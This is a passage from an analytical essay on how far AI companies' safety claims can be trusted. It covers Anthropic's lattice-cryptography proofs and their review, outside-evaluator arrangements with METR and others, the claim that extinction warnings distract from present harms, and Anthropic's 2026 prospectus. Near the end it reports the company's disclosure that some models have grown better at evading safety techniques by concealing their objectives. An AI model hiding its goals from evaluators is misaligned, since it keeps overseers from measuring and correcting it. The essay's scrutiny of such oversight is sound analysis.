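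Anthropic published the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. This check does not depend on who wrote a proof or why. But it covers only the formal statements of the results, and Martin reports that only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) points out that a verified proof also does not necessarily have the security consequences people attribute to it. To determine the actual consequences, somebody had to work out what resources the attack would require against the standards people use.

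A new panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), assessed Anthropic's findings. Anthropic had sent the results to several of the panel's members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel found that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Even against the weakest settings of the two standards, it would take far more than 2^1000 (a 302-digit number) quantum operations.

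The attack is still an advance, because mathematicians also judge a method by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose an old method takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes a million times n. At size 10, the old method needs 1,024 steps and the new one needs 10 million, so the new method doesn't help. At size 40, the old method needs about 1.1 trillion steps and the new one only 40 million. Similarly, CIRG found that enlarging the standards in a certain way would add much less protection against quantum computers than experts had believed. At the standards' present size, older attacks need less computation than the lattice attack.

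The result surprised specialists. Three independent researchers confirmed it to NPR, and one called it a surprise "as a theoretical matter" (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack in the near future, and left open whether the improvements would make the standards easier to break. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods, to choose the highest security level they could support and to combine methods that rest on different mathematics. It also urged NIST to approve more alternatives, even if they were less efficient. On 3 December NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its standards, and it told organisations to speed up the move to post-quantum methods.

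These reviewers have interests too. NIST chose the two standards, and CIRG member Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design both, so they might want to play down an attack. Steve Weis, who announced the panel on social media, works at Anthropic. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) quotes him as saying that the panel is not an Anthropic group, but notes that its website did not explain how it chooses what to review. CIRG's member list shows that another member has a post at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that fought California's first AI safety bill, and states that members serve in a personal capacity. These interests conflict with one another, and the panel's prediction that the attack will improve does not help anyone who wants to defend the standards. Most importantly, the papers are public, so a cryptographer who distrusts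 the panel can redo its estimate.

### Was it a publicity stunt?

The day after Anthropic published, Walsh (2026) accused employees of Anthropic and OpenAI of knowingly causing harm with vague, ominous posts. He wrote in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything* that security staff had to drop useful work to answer questions from journalists and customers about a threat that did not exist.

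He has a point about the weeks before publication. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* lists vague posts from employees among the clues that fed the speculation. People on social media falsely claimed that someone had broken RSA, one of the main methods protecting the web. When Otto asked Anthropic about the rumours over the last weekend, it did not answer. A company might stay silent because the rumours help it or because reviewers have not finished.

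Outsiders spread many of the rumours, though. A cryptographer posted that he had seen a "very significant" result, but added that it did not concern RSA. *Nature* and *The Guardian* ran stories before the papers appeared. Knodel observes that even the creation of CIRG, which was meant to give calm advice, set off more speculation because people took it as a sign of catastrophe. The papers claimed much less than had been rumoured. Vinsel's term fits the commentators fairly well, except that they exaggerated beyond anything the seller had said publicly.

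Walsh infers a plan from its supposed benefits. Like any functional explanation, his needs a mechanism, and evidence of one would be instructions to staff to drop hints, or internal messages welcoming the rumours. The contents of the papers count somewhat against him, since three of the four make lattice cryptography look safer. But they are consistent with the milder suspicion that Anthropic wanted to show off its model, because proving a system secure can display a model's ability as well as attacking one can.

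Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, agreed that a "completely theoretical" result had received too much attention. He also found the result encouraging, because it suggested that AI companies had been trying to break the new standards and that this was the best they had managed. Anthropic's announcement was thus true and useful to the company, and it was also mildly good news for the methods it described.

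### When a speaker's interest matters

A reader who decided that the theorems must be false because Anthropic benefits from them would be committing the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of its source. Lean would accept the same proofs from a rival company or a student. The reader would have a better case if Anthropic had published only a statement that its model had found something alarming. People would then have had to take Anthropic's word for it, and the company's interests would have affected how much they could trust it.

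An interested speaker's word counts for little when the speaker would have said the same thing had it been false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is as dangerous as its maker says, and that the maker would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if it were. The value of the warning depends on how often the maker would issue it about a harmless model:

- If it would do so 30 per cent of the time, the reader's estimate should rise to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43 per cent.
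- If it would do so 90 per cent of the time, the estimate should stay at 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9), or 20 per cent.

In the second case, the warning is not evidence either way about whether the model is dangerous. Lowering the estimate to 5 per cent because the company profits from fear is a mistake, unless the company is more likely to warn about harmless models than about dangerous ones. The company's record helps to show how freely it gives warnings. If it calls every new model dangerous, another warning adds no information, but its warnings deserve more attention if it has described some of its models as harmless.

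An outside test can be informative even when the company's own claim is not. Suppose a reader thinks a warning is 20 per cent likely to be true, and evaluators confirm 90 per cent of true warnings and only 5 per cent of false ones. If they confirm this one, the reader's estimate should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82 per cent, a calculation that does not include the company's motives.

A company can also have different interests in different parts of the same announcement. Anthropic had an obvious reason to emphasise what its model had discovered. A company trying to frighten people would have had no reason to add that the attack was impractical, so that part of the statement deserved more trust, although the admission also protected Anthropic from blame.

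### Who controls the checking

The figure of 82 per cent holds only if readers would have heard about the test whatever it found. Suppose the company can instead commission ten such tests in private and publish one it likes. If the warning is false, the chance that at least one test wrongly confirms it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. If the warning is true, at least one test is almost certain to confirm it. A published confirmation should then raise the reader's estimate from 20 per cent to only about 38 per cent, even though no evaluator has lied.

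Ideology critique becomes useful again here, because a critic can accept every published result and still object to companies deciding what outsiders may examine and what the public hears about it. The published checks can mislead people who take them for the whole record, and so help keep that arrangement in place. The problem would be smaller if AI companies did as CIRG urged and reported what they had tried to break, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each.

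Other discoveries the companies made around the same time show why this is hard. On 2 December, US cybersecurity agencies revealed that AI companies had told them privately about weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

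The two companies have a good reason to keep the methods secret, since criminals and hostile states could use them. The companies also seem to believe their own warning. Both have moved up the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027, which would be an expensive step if they did not believe it. But independent cryptographers cannot test this claim as they tested the lattice papers.

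In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that the experts who know the details have, as he understands it, sworn to keep them secret, and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. Everyone else has had to guess from the wording of official advice which systems are affected. He adds that NIST's statement of confidence seems to cover only the published research. The government also has a stake in the matter, because the National Security Agency both breaks codes and advises on how to protect against code-breaking. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

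### The terms for outside evaluators

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not share everything, because some information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore gave six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees so that they could assess its models and safety practices.

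A Ukrainian news report by Syzov (2026) quotes the main terms of METR's arrangement with Anthropic. METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two organizations fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, but may not reveal what was removed.

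In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication.

OpenAI chose four assessors, which makes it less likely that one friendly organisation will determine what the public hears. Anthropic's terms for METR protect better against misuse of redactions, because a list agreed in advance is harder to expand than a confidentiality rule that can cover almost anything a company has not published. METR also has the right to comment, so readers can learn when something important is missing. However, Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

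A short delay can be sensible if the company needs time to fix a flaw described in a report. It does more harm if it holds a critical report back until after a model's release or a vote on a law. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay therefore matters most if assessors feel unable to refuse.

Removing the veto stops a company from withholding a bad report, which the company with ten private tests could do. It does not help if evaluators never see the weak points, so the agreed scope of an assessment may matter as much as the rules on redaction.

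Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Critics can hold Anthropic to this comparison, as they can hold the companies to their comparisons between AI and nuclear power. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their findings. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is not really independent and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but that rule does not address social ties.

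Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced its terms. The ban on vetoes partly answers the worry about independence, because METR can now publish a report that its friends at Anthropic would hate. But the terms do not give METR a regulator's power to make Anthropic change anything. Both companies' arrangements will be easier to judge after an evaluator has published something seriously damaging, because readers can then see how much of the report the company redacted and whether it let the evaluator stay.

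## The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms

A company's warning can be accurate and still lead people to neglect other problems. Critics say this happens with warnings about existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. They argue that such warnings move attention, money and law away from the people AI harms now, such as the Black patients whom one American health-care program referred for treatment too rarely. They add that this suits AI companies, because nobody can claim damages for an extinction that has not happened. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this demand and disputes it.

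The critics do not need to show that the warnings are false. Even if AI is as dangerous as the companies say, the warnings can be ideological in the critical sense if they lead people to overlook present victims and so let companies avoid answering to those victims.

### The critics' grounds

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres, a philosopher, trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities that match or exceed those of people, to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They connect the two through seven overlapping schools of thought, whose initials spell TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' prejudices survive among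 people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability".

This criticism is based on where the ideas came from, and their origins alone are not enough to support it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped invent the statistical methods that auditors now use to detect discrimination. The claim that the prejudices survive is more serious because it concerns people working today, but a critic would need evidence about those people, not their intellectual predecessors.

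In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues describe the AI safety field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It recruits and keeps members through web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI, then finds like-minded people online and takes a job building language models. Years later, the student realises that the same community is shaping what governments think about AI.

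Ahmed and colleagues also point to the community's funding. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of its projects through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. Many ideology critics leave out this funding mechanism. But this is evidence of an ideology only in the descriptive sense, since cancer researchers also have forums, prizes and rich donors. The community also outlived the fund, so it did not depend on a single patron.

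The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made a milder complaint in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a task force on advanced models. They thought a purely technical research agenda could address neither present harms nor future dangers, and wanted a "sociotechnical" one, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. They did not ask anyone to ignore future dangers. The cuts are weak evidence that companies diverted resources from present harms to safety research, because technology firms were laying off staff of many kinds at the time. Budgets showing that managers moved money from trust and safety teams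 to safety research would be much stronger evidence.

The newest version of this claim, in Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026), concerns AI developers' own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Most of these frameworks set triggers for extra protection against biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. Few have a trigger for a model that treats racial groups differently in hiring, housing or criminal justice. Silva and Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all humanity. In their view, whether people call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on who suffers it.

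A developer could reply that triggers suit dangers that do not exist yet. AI systems already discriminate, so a trigger for discrimination would have gone off long ago, and companies can address it through ordinary testing and policies. That explains some of the omission, but two companies' frameworks do include such harms. NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. The other companies could have done the same, so the omission was a choice.

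### Public attention

These critics claim that extinction warnings affect what the public worries about, what researchers work on and what laws cover. Each of these effects needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the causal steps and disputes them. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction increased investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the resulting speed of development made more people worry about extinction.

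Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested how extinction warnings affect public attention. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided each sample into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines, with their opening lines, on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group, a control, read none. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they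 would matter. Only the third experiment included all three ratings.

If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows what happened to those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
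| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, about three would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

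Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment suggests distraction, but it narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In the clearest result for immediate harms, from the first experiment, people who had read about extinction instead thought AI more capable of causing those harms. Extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, so participants had taken in what they read. In the third experiment, every group still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

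The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes an individual care less about bias or lost jobs. They cannot show the effect of years of coverage, because participants read five short items and answered immediately. The ratings also didn't force participants to choose between dangers. A participant can give both nine out of ten, but an editor who puts a story about extinction on the front page has to leave another story off it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

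Later surveys fit the experiments. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from the end of September, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. Two years of louder warnings had evidently not displaced the fear of misuse. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages dealt with nearby harms such as unemployment and damage to mental health. They argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, which would make extinction a rather poor subject for a company hoping to distract the public.

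### Researchers and their funders

The best figures on research also come from Silva and Oduro, who used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted a paper as safety research if it mainly concerned problems such as misaligned, misused or uncontrollable advanced systems, and as ethics research if it mainly concerned harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 per cent of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 per cent) in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

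Ethics research grew from 318 of 6,946 papers (4.6 per cent) to 1,213 of 20,160 (6.0 per cent), whereas it should have shrunk if safety research had displaced it. Ethics papers that focused on race rose from 17 to 69, or from 0.24 to 0.34 per cent of all papers. Silva and Oduro stress, however, that in 2025 ethics made up only 4.2 per cent of papers at the seven technical conferences, and that more than half of the race-focused papers appeared at three small ethics conferences. A count of papers also cannot show whether ethics would have grown faster without the boom in safety.

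Silva and Oduro's most striking finding is that none of 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. They recognise that this follows partly from their definitions, because they told the model to classify most papers on social bias as ethics. The papers' own vocabulary is a better measure. Of 254 papers in either category that focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety.

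The same data cast some doubt on the view that the field is obsessed with catastrophe. Only 28 of the safety papers dealt mainly with biological risks, scheming by models, methods of controlling them or tests for dangerous abilities. Almost three-quarters concerned how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave as intended. Much of that work also helps a company sell a reliable chatbot. A critic could therefore argue that fear of extinction justifies research the companies would want anyway, though the figures are not enough to confirm this.

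Papers are only a rough guide to funding, and a critic has to distinguish a smaller share of funding from a loss. Suppose ethics research receives $10 million and safety research $2 million, and a new donor then gives safety $30 million. The share going to ethics falls from 83 per cent to 24 per cent, although ethics still receives $10 million. The donation diverts money from ethics only if the donor, or somebody else, would otherwise have given ethics more.

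The sums may soon become far larger. An essay quoted in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, written before Anthropic sold shares to the public, put the charitable pledges of Anthropic's co-founders at about $37.8 billion. That was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, had given away in its history. If much of this goes to safety research, a field that judges AI companies will depend on wealth from one of them. The donors would influence which questions young researchers can make a living studying, and so which dangers look important in ten years, even if they are sincere and would never have funded work on housing discrimination.

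### What the laws cover

Critics can cite some clear texts to support this claim. Software that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not count as a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, and Google's 2026 proposal would leave such software mostly to existing law.

A narrow law does not necessarily displace a broader one. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both software used in hiring and the most powerful general-purpose models. None of the concessions that weakened SB 53 traded away a protection against discrimination. A critic could make a much better case from a bill that lost such a protection because legislators had dealt with catastrophe instead. Such a bill is most likely to be found in Congress, since a federal law limited to catastrophic risk could override state laws on everyday harms. Anthropic asked in 2026 for any override to be narrow, which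 counts in its favour on this charge.

Some politicians took up this criticism early. The UK House of Lords warned that exaggerated apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In a November 2023 speech, US Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) criticized Harris's speech for still tying policy to the idea of "safe AI".

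Some people also oppose rules on present harms for reasons unrelated to extinction warnings. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Semafor, in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that widening the term was a "purposeful confusion" that benefited people preoccupied with diversity. Silva and Oduro themselves note that research and policy associated with diversity are under political attack. If a legislature drops a rule on discrimination, that hostility may explain the decision better than anything an AI company has said about superintelligence.

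### Who believes the companies

Most Americans do not seem to trust AI companies. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February, and The Next Web (2026) reports that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly and 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), nearly three in four said technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm.

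Judging by these polls, most Americans accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that the companies can handle it. They may have learned of the danger from scientists, films or their own use of chatbots, so the polls do not show that the companies convinced them of it. And 86 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted independent safety standards for AI companies, which a company would be unlikely to want if it were warning people in order to be left alone.

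Sociologists had a similar argument about capitalism. The dominant ideology thesis, which draws on Marx's remarks on ruling ideas, holds that workers put up with capitalism because they have absorbed its beliefs. Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner named the thesis in order to attack it, in a 1978 article by Abercrombie and Turner and a 1980 book by all three. They found little sign that subordinate groups had ever accepted ruling ideas. *Ideology and Classes*, a summary of the article, quotes their remark that churches could hardly dispense the "opium of the masses" when the working class "was absent from the churches".

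Abercrombie and his co-authors thought ruling ideas mainly affected the rulers. The encyclopedia entry *dominant ideology thesis* explains that Catholic teaching on marriage and a code of honour helped feudal landowners keep estates within the family. Peasants and factory hands worked because they had to eat, a pressure Marx called the "dull compulsion of economic relations".

Therborn, in *The New Questions of Subjectivity*, agreed with the three sociologists that belief in the rulers' right to rule does little to keep people obedient. But he complained that they had defined their target in three different ways and refuted only one of these versions, without showing that the Marxists they named held it. He also rejected their conclusion that people had said too much about ideology. Hill later acknowledged that the first decade of Thatcherism, when British politics moved sharply towards the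 free market, appeared to challenge their findings.

Their account nevertheless fits the polls quite well. The Pew survey that recorded Americans' distrust of chatbot makers also found them using chatbots more than ever. "Compulsion" suits an employee whose firm has adopted a chatbot, but it is too strong a word for someone who looks things up or passes the time with one. In both cases, the chatbot's maker can get the user's business without their trust. If safety claims do ideological work, they are therefore more likely to do it among people closer to power.

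Legislators are the best-documented case, because statutes are evidence of what they believed. In SB 53 they adopted the companies' own format for safety plans, which is a sign of the companies' influence. This doesn't prove that legislators trusted the companies, since they made the plans compulsory, and scientists with no AI company to protect, such as Geoffrey Hinton, had also been asking for legislation on catastrophic risk.

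Employees need a justification most, because they build the systems. Ahmed and her colleagues' imaginary student goes to work on language models because of the danger, and a company that competes for scarce engineers gains from that belief even if no customer shares it. Pay could also explain why engineers take these jobs. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask which employees turned down better-paid work elsewhere, and what they did when they lost faith in their employer's safety claims, as some did publicly in 2026.

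Investors have the least need for claims of danger because they can look at sales, and a warning that a product might kill people is also a warning about lawsuits and regulation. Such warnings may persuade some investors that a model is powerful, but nobody has separated that effect from the impression the model itself makes.

### Whether both harms can have a place

Many people who worry about extinction deny that this worry competes with concern about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one concern about AI usually strengthens another, and cites Hoes and Gilardi as showing that the distraction claim is false. That goes beyond what they tested. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

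There are also practical reasons to treat present harms and extinction risk together. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does today can make later catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. A country whose citizens no longer believe any public source, for instance, would respond badly to an engineered epidemic. In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford that brought safety researchers together with specialists in fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024).

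The reply is convincing where a single measure serves both purposes. Whistleblower protection helps an engineer who finds racial bias as much as one who finds a route to a biological weapon, if the law covers both. SB 53 protects only the second engineer, and extending it to the first would have helped more people with little extra effort. The reply is weaker where resources are fixed. If an agency has ten inspectors, each one it assigns to frontier models is unavailable to examine hiring software.

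Some advocates also openly rank the harms. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, as saying in 2023 that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, but it would justify neglecting present harms only if extinction were likely enough and diverting effort from those harms would reduce the danger. Tegmark was not speaking for an AI company, so the ranking does not always come from people who profit from it.

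*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes to settle the dispute by defining safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It also presents evidence that people in the field often speak and act as though the term meant something narrower. The difference has practical consequences. Several papers in Silva and Oduro's collection found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave well, harmed speakers of African American English. Under the broad definition, these were safety failures, and the engineers who built the systems should have had to fix them before release. The researchers who found the problem presented it as a matter of ethics, and few companies' safety frameworks require anyone to act on ethical problems.

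## Anthropic's 2026 share offering and the safety advocates who opposed it

Anthropic's first public sale of shares, in November 2026, provides evidence that opinion polls cannot about how safety claims affect a company's standing with its investors, customers and staff. Before such a sale, a company must publish a prospectus that describes its business, owners and risks. Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

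When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) reported that 1.127 billion shares had been sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. Two days earlier, Anthropic (2026) had announced that existing shareholders were selling 23.6 million of those shares, worth about $2 billion, so nearly all the money went to the company. On the day of that announcement, a coalition that included many safety researchers declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company".

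### Why a prospectus is better evidence than a blog post

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its registration statement contained an important falsehood or a misleading omission. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company that exaggerates in a blog post runs much less legal risk. An article in The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little downside, because doing so set it apart from its competitors. The article argues that a prospectus is different because the company makes its statements "under liability".

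The law discourages some kinds of exaggeration more than others, though. Hardly anyone can sue over a warning about a disaster that never came, so a warning in a prospectus is only modest evidence that the company takes the danger seriously. Boasts are riskier, because people who bought the shares could sue if Anthropic told investors that its reputation for safety brought in customers and knew this was false. A critic who wants to learn what safety is worth to the company should therefore look hardest at how it describes its strengths.

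In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) singled out one strength, recursive self-improvement, or using AI systems to build better AI systems. He called it the core business plan and wrote that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, Anthropic expected investors to care more about growth than about caution.

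### What safety earns and what it costs

Anthropic's leaders have been open about the commercial value of safety. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company's safety-first positioning assured corporate buyers that its models were less risky than competitors'. He said this to a magazine, so it lacks the legal weight of a prospectus. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told an audience at the Nasdaq stock exchange hours before trading began that Anthropic differed from other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

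Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If the company's reputation for safety accounted for even 1 per cent of that, it was worth $168 million in three months. Nobody outside the company knows whether the true share is higher, or zero. Records of why customers chose Claude over a rival would help to estimate it.

Those customers may also want a different kind of safety than safety advocates do. A bank buying a chatbot mainly wants one that will not leak its clients' records or follow a fraudster's instructions. A company racing to build self-improving AI can sell the bank such a chatbot, so the bank's business gives the company a reason to make reliable products but no reason to slow down.

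Anthropic has also lost business because of its positions. In February it refused to allow the US military unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's decision in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and could lead customers to delay buying or not buy at all.

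Anthropic also warned that its public positions and policy advocacy "have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism from powerful politicians, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is better evidence than most risk warnings because the criticism had already begun. Anthropic listed investigations and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas as possible consequences, but said it expected to continue its advocacy.

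These costs make it harder to argue that Anthropic takes its positions on safety only because they are profitable, but they don't show that the positions lose it money overall. A rival that accepted the Pentagon's terms would have kept its federal sales but might have lost engineers who object to autonomous weapons. Investors' reactions are also uncertain. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this could make some investors value the shares less.

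Even a large commercial benefit would not show that the safety work is insincere or useless. A hospital with few infections attracts patients, who are right to go there. But the income gives the hospital a reason to advertise its record and perhaps to exaggerate it, so someone has to check the number of infections.

### Extinction as a risk to shareholders

Anthropic's list of risks runs to 69,800 words, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, which sold its first shares in 2012 as Facebook. Quantinuum's total shows that a company can write a very long list without expecting to endanger humanity.

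Anthropic's warnings to investors were more unusual in content. As Nolan reports, the company said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people within the company share this concern. It wrote that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. It said some models had become better at getting around safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". It also said the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

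Nolan considered these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever made by a company about to sell shares, but Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly. Both can be right, because Nolan was comparing Anthropic with ordinary companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing the prospectus with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. The prospectus does not mention that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent.

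Investors bought the shares anyway. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day, 17 per cent above the offer price, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). These purchases are poor evidence of whether buyers believed the warning. Suppose one of Anthropic's shares will be worth $120 in a year and the same money invested elsewhere will be worth $110, unless AI kills everyone, in which case both will be worth nothing. The expected values are $96 and $88 if the chance of extinction is 20 per cent, and $120 and $110 if it is zero. The share is the better purchase in both cases, so an investor who fully believes the warning can still buy.

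A disaster short of extinction could ruin Anthropic without ruining other companies. Investors therefore have a financial reason to worry about lawsuits and insurance, but hardly any to worry about extinction, which would affect everyone whether or not they owned shares. For this reason, Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. Securities law requires a company to warn the people who buy its shares, while other people have to rely on what it chooses to disclose or on laws such as California's SB 53.

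### Who controls Anthropic

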